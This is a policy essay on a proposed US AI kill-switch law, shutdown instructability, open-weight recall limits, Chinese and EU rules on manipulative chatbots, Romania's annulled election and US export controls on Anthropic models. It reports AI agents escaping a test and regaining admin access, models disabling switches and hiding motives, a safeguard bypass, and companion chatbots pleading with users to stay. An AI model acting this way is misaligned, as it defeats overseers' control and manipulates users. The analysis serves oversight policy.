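The sponsors' press release presents the bill as a response to two events, though the bill probably covers neither. The first was the Hugging Face intrusion. The second was the discovery in June of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, after which the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

The bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The unreleased model, which did most of the damage, would also fall outside the bill because OpenAI did not offer it to customers. The sponsors could close the testing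 gap by ending the exemption once a test affects someone else's computers.

The Fable 5 case was one of misuse, in which people had found a way to make the model help with hacking. The model was not pursuing a goal of its own or resisting shutdown, and nobody had shown $100 million in damage. Lieu writes that the episode proves the need for his bill because Washington had to improvise with a trade law. The trade law was a poor fit, as he says, but under his bill DHS would have had to wait for a covered incident before acting.

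DHS would often learn of an incident too late to stop it. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the whole break-in at Hugging Face took two and a half days. In a fast attack, the duty to maintain a switch would matter more than the government's power to order its use. That power is better suited to slower cases, such as a company that keeps a profitable model running after several reports of concealment.

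### Having a switch and leaving it alone

The bill requires a kill switch, but a developer can have a working switch and a model that tries to stop anyone from using it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch, or at least trying to. Leaving the switch alone is a separate property of the model, which computer scientists have defined formally.

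Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt call it shutdown instructability in *Human Control* (2023). In their model, an agent acts, a person sees something of what has happened and may order a shutdown, and the agent then stops or continues. Let U be the value of the outcome to that person, with zero meaning no net benefit or harm. In simplified form, the agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

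- Obedience: if the person orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- Vigilance: the agent leaves the person able and ready to order a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, the expected value of U from continuing is below zero.
- Caution: if the agent is shut down, the expected value of U is at least zero, so it has not already done, or set in motion, more harm than good.

An agent that is obedient, vigilant and cautious should do the person no net harm on average. Obedience alone guarantees much less. An agent managing a company's payments might always stop when told to, but edit the accounts so that nobody sees a reason to stop it. That agent fails on vigilance. If it stops on command but has already scheduled a hundred bad payments for the next morning, it fails on caution.

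A perfect switch would not have been enough for OpenAI in July either, since for days nobody there knew that the agents needed stopping.

Two of the bill's covered incidents correspond to these conditions. Sabotaging a shutdown order is a failure of obedience, and hiding an action from a monitor undermines vigilance. The bill treats both as events to report after release but does not require developers to test for them beforehand. Lieu has said a bill on testing will follow.

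A developer that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down without relying on the model to comply. It can put the switch in separate software that can block the model from running, as OpenAI has done. This works only as long as the model cannot alter that software or move its weights elsewhere. The better a model is at breaking into computers, the more the developer depends on it not trying to do either.

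### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A downloaded open-weight model works without contacting its developer. If the developer put a check for stop orders into the accompanying software, a user could delete the check or use other software.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a current example. Here is how the bill's actions would apply to a downloaded copy of it and to a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

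| Action | Model on its developer's servers | Downloaded copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop output | The developer's servers refuse requests | Only the person running the copy can stop it |
| End users' access | The developer closes accounts | The user needs no account |
| Suspend one user | The developer blocks that account | Moonshot may not know who the user is |
| Shut down | The developer stops every copy it runs | Moonshot can stop only its own service |
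| Throttle | The developer limits requests per minute | The user's hardware sets the speed |
| Disable a capability | The developer changes the model or adds a filter | The user can keep the old version |
| Preserve records | The developer has the logs | Logs exist only if the user keeps them |

Lieu compares his bill to the recall of contaminated food or faulty cars. A hosted model is easier to recall than either, since the developer can withdraw it from every customer within minutes. The comparison fails for an open-weight model, because a car owner usually wants the brakes repaired, while a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards will not return it. A website can delete the original file, which slows new downloads. But if 10,000 people have copies and 99% of them cooperate, 100 people still have the model and can make more copies.

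In an August CNBC interview, which his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models and that it was difficult to know what to do about them. He is mostly right, but the bill contains no general exemption for these models. A large cloud company that hosted Kimi K3 for paying customers could be a covered entity if it met both thresholds. It would then need a switch for its own service, while someone running the same model at home would not.

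The bill therefore applies mainly to the models that are easiest to stop. It could give a developer a reason to publish a model's weights instead of hosting it, though few companies would give up $500 million in revenue to avoid building a switch. For open-weight models, the useful controls are those applied before release, when a developer can still test the model and decide not to publish it, and those that protect other things, such as the computers an attacker wants to enter.

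### State laws and Anthropic's alternative

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Gamecytus' *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes Silicon Valley's resistance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

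SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, as well as the model itself and all versions derived from it, as far as the developer controlled them. The vetoed bill would have required developers to have this ability before they began training. It went further in this respect than the AI Kill Switch Act, since it would have applied to a research model that no customer had used. Limiting the definition to what the developer controlled also made it clear that nobody would have to recall downloaded copies.

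After the veto, California turned to disclosure. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a kill switch. Disclosure costs companies less and lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises, but it does not by itself stop a model.

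Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, that would let officials block a model only if they first showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, DHS acts first and a court may review the decision later.

The choice between them depends on how quickly the harm would arrive. A two-day hearing is useless if an agent attacking a power grid will succeed in three hours, but there is time for a judge if officials are worried about what a model might do next month. It seems better to combine the two by letting DHS order an immediate stop that would lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. Under the present text, a company might have to wait at least that long for the Secretary's reply.

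### Objections to the switch

*Political abuse.* An administration could use the power to switch off a company's main product to punish that company. The Next Web notes that DHS belongs to an administration that has barred Anthropic from federal contracts and called it "radical left", after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The bill's safeguards are a report to Congress, a requirement of proportionality and the right to go to court, but they mostly operate after the model is off. The broad definition of loss of control would also make it easy to find an incident. Once an incident has occurred, an order may include suspending users whom the Secretary has identified as likely to violate a company's terms of service, and those terms can be very broad.

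Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, avoids the problem in his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by leaving the decision to the companies. This has the opposite weakness, since a company loses money for every hour its model is off.

*Services that depend on the model.* When Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill without a vote on 16 September, Senator Rand Paul objected. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lieu's bill would not require this, because doctors' offices fall below its threshold of $500 million in earnings from a frontier model. But a doctor whose software runs on such a model could lose it during the working day. When DHS writes its rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure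 and the option of moving services to an earlier model. A firm requirement for backups would be better, because a hospital can't arrange one in the minutes after an order. Backups would also make officials less reluctant to use the switch.

*Copies abroad.* DHS can require an American company to stop its servers in Ireland as well as in Virginia. It has no such power over a foreign developer, a thief who has stolen the weights, or a server to which a model has copied itself. This limits the bill's reach but is only a weak argument against it, because a fast switch makes such copies less likely. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the transfer takes about 22 hours, which gives people much more time to notice and stop it.

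Customers abroad may worry that Washington could switch off a model they rely on. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article, connects the report with foreign governments' growing unease. The bill contains no promise to consult those governments. A German hospital group that fears a sudden shutdown order, for example, could choose a less capable model that it can run itself. A measure meant to keep AI under control could therefore divide the market and move some users to models that nobody can recall.

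*A target for attackers.* Someone who took over a developer's switch could cut off millions of customers at once. This danger exists without the bill, because companies can already take their hosted models offline. Under the bill, DHS would give the order and the company would carry it out, so the government would not operate the switch directly. Engineers would still face a hard choice about what happens when the switch breaks. OpenAI's system refuses all requests if someone tampers with it, which stops an escaping agent from disabling it but lets a saboteur cause an outage by damaging it. If the model kept running instead, an agent could avoid shutdown by breaking the switch. Developers could let one employee suspend a single job and require two to shut down a whole service, though this would slow the decision.

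The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* dismisses as science fiction the idea that a rogue AI could change the passwords on its own servers and lock out the people trying to stop it. That is too dismissive, because in July agents at OpenAI used keys they had found to regain administrator access to an internal service. The scenario is a reason to keep the switch where the model can't reach it, for example in the power supply.

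### The bill's chances

Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Lieu wants a vote before then. In September Kennedy thought his own, simpler idea was the only one Congress could pass soon. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill in general "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them.

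The larger dispute in Congress is about state law. As introduced, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new audit, incident-reporting and risk-disclosure requirements on developers. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Lieu also opposes making federal rules a ceiling on state protections. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so if his bill lapses, he can reintroduce it in January from a stronger position.

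## Rules against algorithmic manipulation in China and Europe

A kill switch does little to stop algorithmic manipulation, because a manipulative system often works as its owner intends. China and the European Union both have binding rules against such systems, but they differ in what a regulator has to prove. A Chinese regulator can sometimes prove a violation from one evening's chat log, while a European regulator has to show that a system distorts people's decisions and is likely to cause significant harm.

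People can also manipulate an algorithm so that it spreads their message, for example by running thousands of fake accounts that like the same video until the platform recommends it widely. Regulators have to act against a company that profits from a chatbot pleading with users to stay online, but they need a video platform's help against fake accounts, because the accounts target the platform, which holds most of the evidence about them. The platform may still be slow to remove accounts that bring it traffic.

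### Recommendation algorithms in China

China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) took effect on 1 March 2022 and cover services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate what people see. Article 8 forbids providers from setting up models that violate laws or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". A shopping app that shows hasty buyers a countdown clock would probably breach this rule. An inspector would not have to find a customer who had been harmed, but would have to decide what "excessive" means, because the provisions don't define it.

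Other clauses are easier to check. Under Article 17, users must be able to turn off personalised recommendations or the whole recommendation service, and the provider must then stop "immediately". Users can also delete the labels the algorithm has attached to them, such as "buys in haste". Article 21 bans unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's habits. An inspector could test for this by setting up two accounts with different shopping histories and comparing the prices each is shown.

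Providers that refuse to correct a breach of Article 8 or 17 risk a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine is trivial for a large shopping platform, but the authorities can also order the platform to suspend updates, which would cost it far more.

### Companion services in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like companion services on 27 December 2025. Carnegie Endowment researchers saw the draft as a significant step beyond content control to addressing psychological harm and other social risks. They thought its impact would depend on whether it covered only companion apps or virtually all chatbots.

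Five agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. It is hard to say whether the Measures cover a general chatbot that a user has gradually come to treat as a friend.

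One change in the wording concerns control directly. In the December draft, Article 3 gave preventing "abuse and loss of control" as an aim of supervision. The agencies removed those words from the final version, which instead encourages services to strive for good. The specific duties matter more than this statement of aims, and several of them would limit a manipulative design:

- Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence (Article 10).
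- They must remind users to watch the time whenever continuous use passes another two hours (Article 18).
- When a user asks to leave, they must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by carrying on the conversation (Article 19).
- They may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors (Article 14).

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In the full text of the rules, the reminder applies to all users, and dependent users must also get pop-ups telling them that they are talking to an AI.

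A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Its report to the provincial regulator must cover users' ages, how long they use the service and how it handles crises, so regulators receive evidence before anyone complains.

The measures also reduce users' privacy. A provider can notice dependence or extreme distress only by monitoring intimate conversations, and it must notify a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user seems about to harm himself. Doing so could save a life, but some users may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know this can happen.

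### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation that cover any AI system, including a general-purpose chatbot. Point (a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Both bans have applied since February 2025, well before the postponed duties on human oversight.

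In its guidelines, the European Commission breaks each ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. For point (a), a regulator has to establish that:

1. someone put the system on the market, put it into service or used it
2. the system employs one of the forbidden techniques
3. the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have
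4. this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. Point (b) requires the exploitation of a vulnerability instead of a forbidden technique, and the regulator need not show an impaired ability to make informed decisions. The Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people already have less of that ability.

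A company can violate the EU's rules on manipulation even if it meant no harm. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them, or because manipulation earns it better ratings from human evaluators. This reading is sensible because a chatbot rewarded in training for long conversations can learn to plead with its users without anyone instructing it to.

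Ordinary persuasion remains legal. The Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by its openness and its respect for the person's own judgment. A shop may recommend products based on a customer's stated preferences, but it is manipulating her if it secretly reads her emotions and raises the price when she is most likely to buy.

These interpretations do not bind the courts. According to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case must be assessed individually.

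### A chatbot that asks a lonely man to stay

In a hypothetical case, a 40-year-old man who lives alone talks to a companion chatbot every evening from eight o'clock. At eleven he types that he is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without him and begs him to stay. He stays until one in the morning, and this happens most nights.

In China, the regulator does not need to prove that the man suffered. The best evidence would be the chat log, in which he asks to leave and the service keeps talking. Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids this kind of obstruction. The provider might reply that "I'm going to bed" is not a command to log off and that he could have closed the window, but that defence looks weak because the article covers requests made by keyword as well as by clicking. The regulator could also use the log to check whether reminders appeared soon after ten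 o'clock and midnight.

Article 19 does not apply if the chatbot begs a user to stay before he has mentioned leaving. The regulator could turn to the ban on designing for dependence and look for internal documents, such as a target for how many minutes users stay after saying goodbye. Article 8 also directly bans making users emotionally dependent, but only where the service panders excessively to the user and damages his real relationships. This ban may not cover a user who was already lonely and had few relationships to damage.

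In the EU, point (b) would probably not help him. The European Commission excludes loneliness from the social and economic situations that point (b) covers, because anyone can be lonely. The provision could help him if he were 15, or 80 with declining mental capacity. Chinese law has a similar gap. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two Chinese legal scholars, criticise the measures because they identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose also considering users' mental state.

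That leaves point (a), under which a plea that exploits guilt can count as a manipulative technique even if the man recognises it, provided that he cannot resist it. The regulator could show that the plea changes behaviour by comparing users who received it with users who received a plain goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, reports a similar comparison. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye raised engagement afterwards by up to 14 times. The paper also found such replies to roughly 40% of 1,200 farewells on six companion apps.

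Harm is the hardest part of the EU's ban on manipulative AI to prove. The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The ban covers one that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. The other uses human-like features to keep people engaged, but the Commission considers it lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A man who loses two hours of sleep to an app on 200 nights a year falls somewhere between these examples. One short night does little damage, but he loses 400 hours over the year, and the Commission counts cumulative effects and a person's vulnerability. The provider could answer that he was sleeping badly before he downloaded the app. A regulator might need months of records and a psychologist's report.

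| | China, recommendation provisions | China, companion measures | EU, Article 5(1)(a) | EU, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation services | Continuing emotional interaction | Any AI system | Any AI system |
| Forbids | Leading users to addiction or excessive consumption | Inducing dependence, manipulating decisions, obstructing exit | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation |
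| Proof of harm | Not required by Article 8 | Required for some bans, but not for obstructing exit | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Highest fine | 100,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The sizes of the fines help explain why the burdens of proof differ. A Chinese provider risks a fine of at most about $30,000, although the authorities can also order it to stop the service. App stores must also act against apps that break the rules, for instance by displaying a warning or removing them. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the EU's bans narrowly because the fine is so large.

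European consumer law may suit the man's case better than the AI Act. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a transaction. The Commission's guidance on that law treats continuing to use an online service as such a decision. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumers' federation BEUC, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It found EU law promising but limited in practice against designs that cause dependency.

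Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users that they are AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A user who already knows this would benefit more from a rule like China's on letting users leave, which would place almost no burden on an honest provider.

### People who manipulate an algorithm

Article 14 of China's 2022 provisions addresses campaigns that flood a platform with fake accounts. Neither the companion rules nor Article 5 was written for such campaigns. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, Article 14 forbids false registrations, false likes and manipulated search rankings. But it applies to providers of recommendation services, so it covers a platform that rigs its own rankings more clearly than an outsider who deceives the platform.

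The EU relies mainly on the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The largest platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including deliberate manipulation by outsiders. A regulator has to show that the platform's precautions were inadequate, but doesn't have to identify the manipulators or prove that they changed anyone's mind.

### Romania's annulled election

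On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him far lower, and he had declared no campaign spending. Videos promoting him had spread widely on TikTok.

Ten days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports on the campaign. The domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these accounts dated from 2016 and had been almost dormant until then. According to the reports, one TikTok user had paid $381,000 within a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu. The Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, but on 6 December it annulled the whole election, two days before the runoff and after voting had begun abroad. It cited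 undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

There is fairly strong evidence of hidden, paid promotion, but much weaker evidence of who was behind the campaign. The declassified reports compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere but contained no direct proof that Moscow had ordered this one. Later that December, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The existence of a coordinated network is also disputed. In February 2026, the Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee published material in which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign.

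Nobody has shown how many votes the TikTok campaign for Georgescu changed. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so at least that many of his voters would have had to stay at home to keep him out of the runoff. TikTok may have won him that many votes, but he also appealed to voters who were angry at the established parties, and nobody can separate the two effects by counting accounts and views.

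The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. This seems right, because a losing government could otherwise use secret reports to cancel a result. Romania's electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. In September prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, which he denies. Because the charge concerns later events, it cannot establish what the accounts did before the vote.

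The timing condition also applies to elections, where the deadline is polling day. If the intelligence service was right about the accounts, TikTok had about two weeks to find and remove them before the vote. The public learned of them ten days after the first round, when the only choices left were to accept the result or cancel it.

### The EU's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to protect its recommendation system from coordinated manipulation and how it handled political advertising and paid political content. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act. By February 2026, nine months after Romania's new election, it had not announced a finding in the election case.

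That month the Commission did announce preliminary findings against TikTok in a separate case about addictive design. It objected to endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the highly personalised feed. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective, partly because users can easily dismiss them. If that is correct, China's two-hour reminders may not achieve much either, since users can close a pop-up just as easily. A design change that ends the conversation when the user says goodnight does not rely on the user's willpower.

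### How persuasive chatbots are

The Romanian campaign used short videos and paid influencers. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections one by one, and researchers have tested how much difference that makes. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group. They also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims for accuracy.

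Conversation shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message did, depending on the model. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, the average shift was about 16 points, and about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Tailoring the arguments to a person's characteristics added less than a point. Further training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. With extra training, even a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Limits on only the largest models would therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

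The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setting, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones, so the result does not prove that false claims persuade better than true ones.

These results do not fit Article 5 well. The European Commission gives personalised messages that exploit someone's data as an example of manipulation, but personalisation made little difference in these experiments. A stream of arguments and evidence looks like lawful persuasion, even if nearly a third of the claims are wrong. A regulator could call the false claims deceptive, but the Commission generally exempts incidental errors by a chatbot whose provider has warned users and added safeguards. That exemption should not protect a company that trains a model to persuade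 and knows from its own tests that the model's accuracy falls.

A companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters there already had firm opinions of both candidates.

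Both studies measured what people said about their opinions or voting intentions, not how they voted. Participants were also paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign has to get an uninterested voter to talk to its chatbot for several minutes, and its opponents can use one too. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. A person who talks to the same companion every night for a year might be much easier to influence, or might learn to ignore it, and nobody can tell which from experiments with a single conversation.

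### Do these rules let governments control speech?

A government with the power to punish manipulation can use it against opponents by calling them manipulators, and China's rules show that this concern is justified. In Toner and colleagues' translation, the provisions that let users turn off recommendations also require platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" on their front pages and to carry news only from state-approved sources. Article 14 links its ban on fake likes to acts "influencing online public opinion", a phrase that could describe any successful campaign. In the companion measures, the article that forbids emotional dependence first forbids content that undermines the socialist system or spreads "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past.

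European rules contain nothing comparable, but critics see the same danger there. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Munich Security Conference that Romania had cancelled an election on an intelligence agency's flimsy suspicions. A Romanian court annulled the election, and it did not do so under the Digital Services Act. Still, the case shows that a state may go as far as annulling an election once it decides that voters have been misled.

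Supporters of regulation reply that duties on a product's design need not restrict its content. This is true of many of the duties in both systems. An inspector can check whether an off switch works, whether the chatbot stops when asked and whether a reminder appears after two hours, all without considering the conversation's content. Inspectors can also look for fake accounts by their behaviour. If 500 accounts become active on the same day and post the same comment within a minute, they are suspicious whichever candidate they support.

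Other duties are harder to separate from speech. Someone has to read a plea to stay to decide whether it is manipulative, although the answer need not depend on any political opinion. Changing a recommendation system changes which posts people see, so officials who dislike a movement could demand a redesign that makes its posts less visible. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the constitution can protect, but did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to consider harm to "civic discourse", and officials with different politics could disagree about what harms it.

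A useful test of these rules is whether the regulator would reach the same decision if the message favoured the other side. China's exit rule passes this test, but its demand for mainstream values does not. Removing fake accounts passes if the platform looks for the same signs of coordination for every candidate. During an election, the platform should also publish what it removed and why within a day or two, so that a candidate who thinks it has silenced real supporters can challenge the decision before people vote.

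## US limits on access to AI models that can find security flaws

A government can decide who may use an AI system. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department did so by placing export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of concern that people could use them to break into computers. It lifted the controls 18 days later. Limiting access can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally good model, but for the first two weeks the June order took the models away from defenders too.

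### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers check its conversations and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

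Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon raised the matter with the government, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted because the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the flaws minor and previously known and complaining that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

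The order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner.

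The law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two powers behind the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

Both are an awkward fit for the order. Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export, but it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not have that power yet. The military intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally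 to civilians from countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

Four members of the House, including Ted Lieu, questioned the order on 18 June in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

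### What ended it

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

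The order probably did not prevent any attacks. Anthropic tested less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but Commerce could have tested the claim. If the claim is right, anyone the order cut off from Fable 5 could have done the same work with a model that is free to download.

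A better argument for the order is that one bypass might lead to another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so somebody who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says nobody has found such a universal bypass but expects that somebody eventually will. A pause of a few days to check how far the Amazon technique reached would have been reasonable, but the order is harder to defend because it did not tell the company what it had to repair.

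Lutnick also kept the power to change the list of approved users "at any time". On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

### How customers, allies and China reacted

Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people who repair software, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that a nationality rule can also affect business customers, because it can cover indirect use. If a bank in Boston builds a controlled model into its internal software, it may have to bar an Indian programmer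 from using that software.

Allied governments saw how quickly Washington could cut them off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron used a G7 meeting the following week to seek ways to give Europeans access through trusted partners, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. A United Arab Emirates official asked for shared standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

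Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. At the time, Barack Obama reassured Americans that a US surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Distrust of American technology companies outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded "sovereign AI" projects in some 46 countries.

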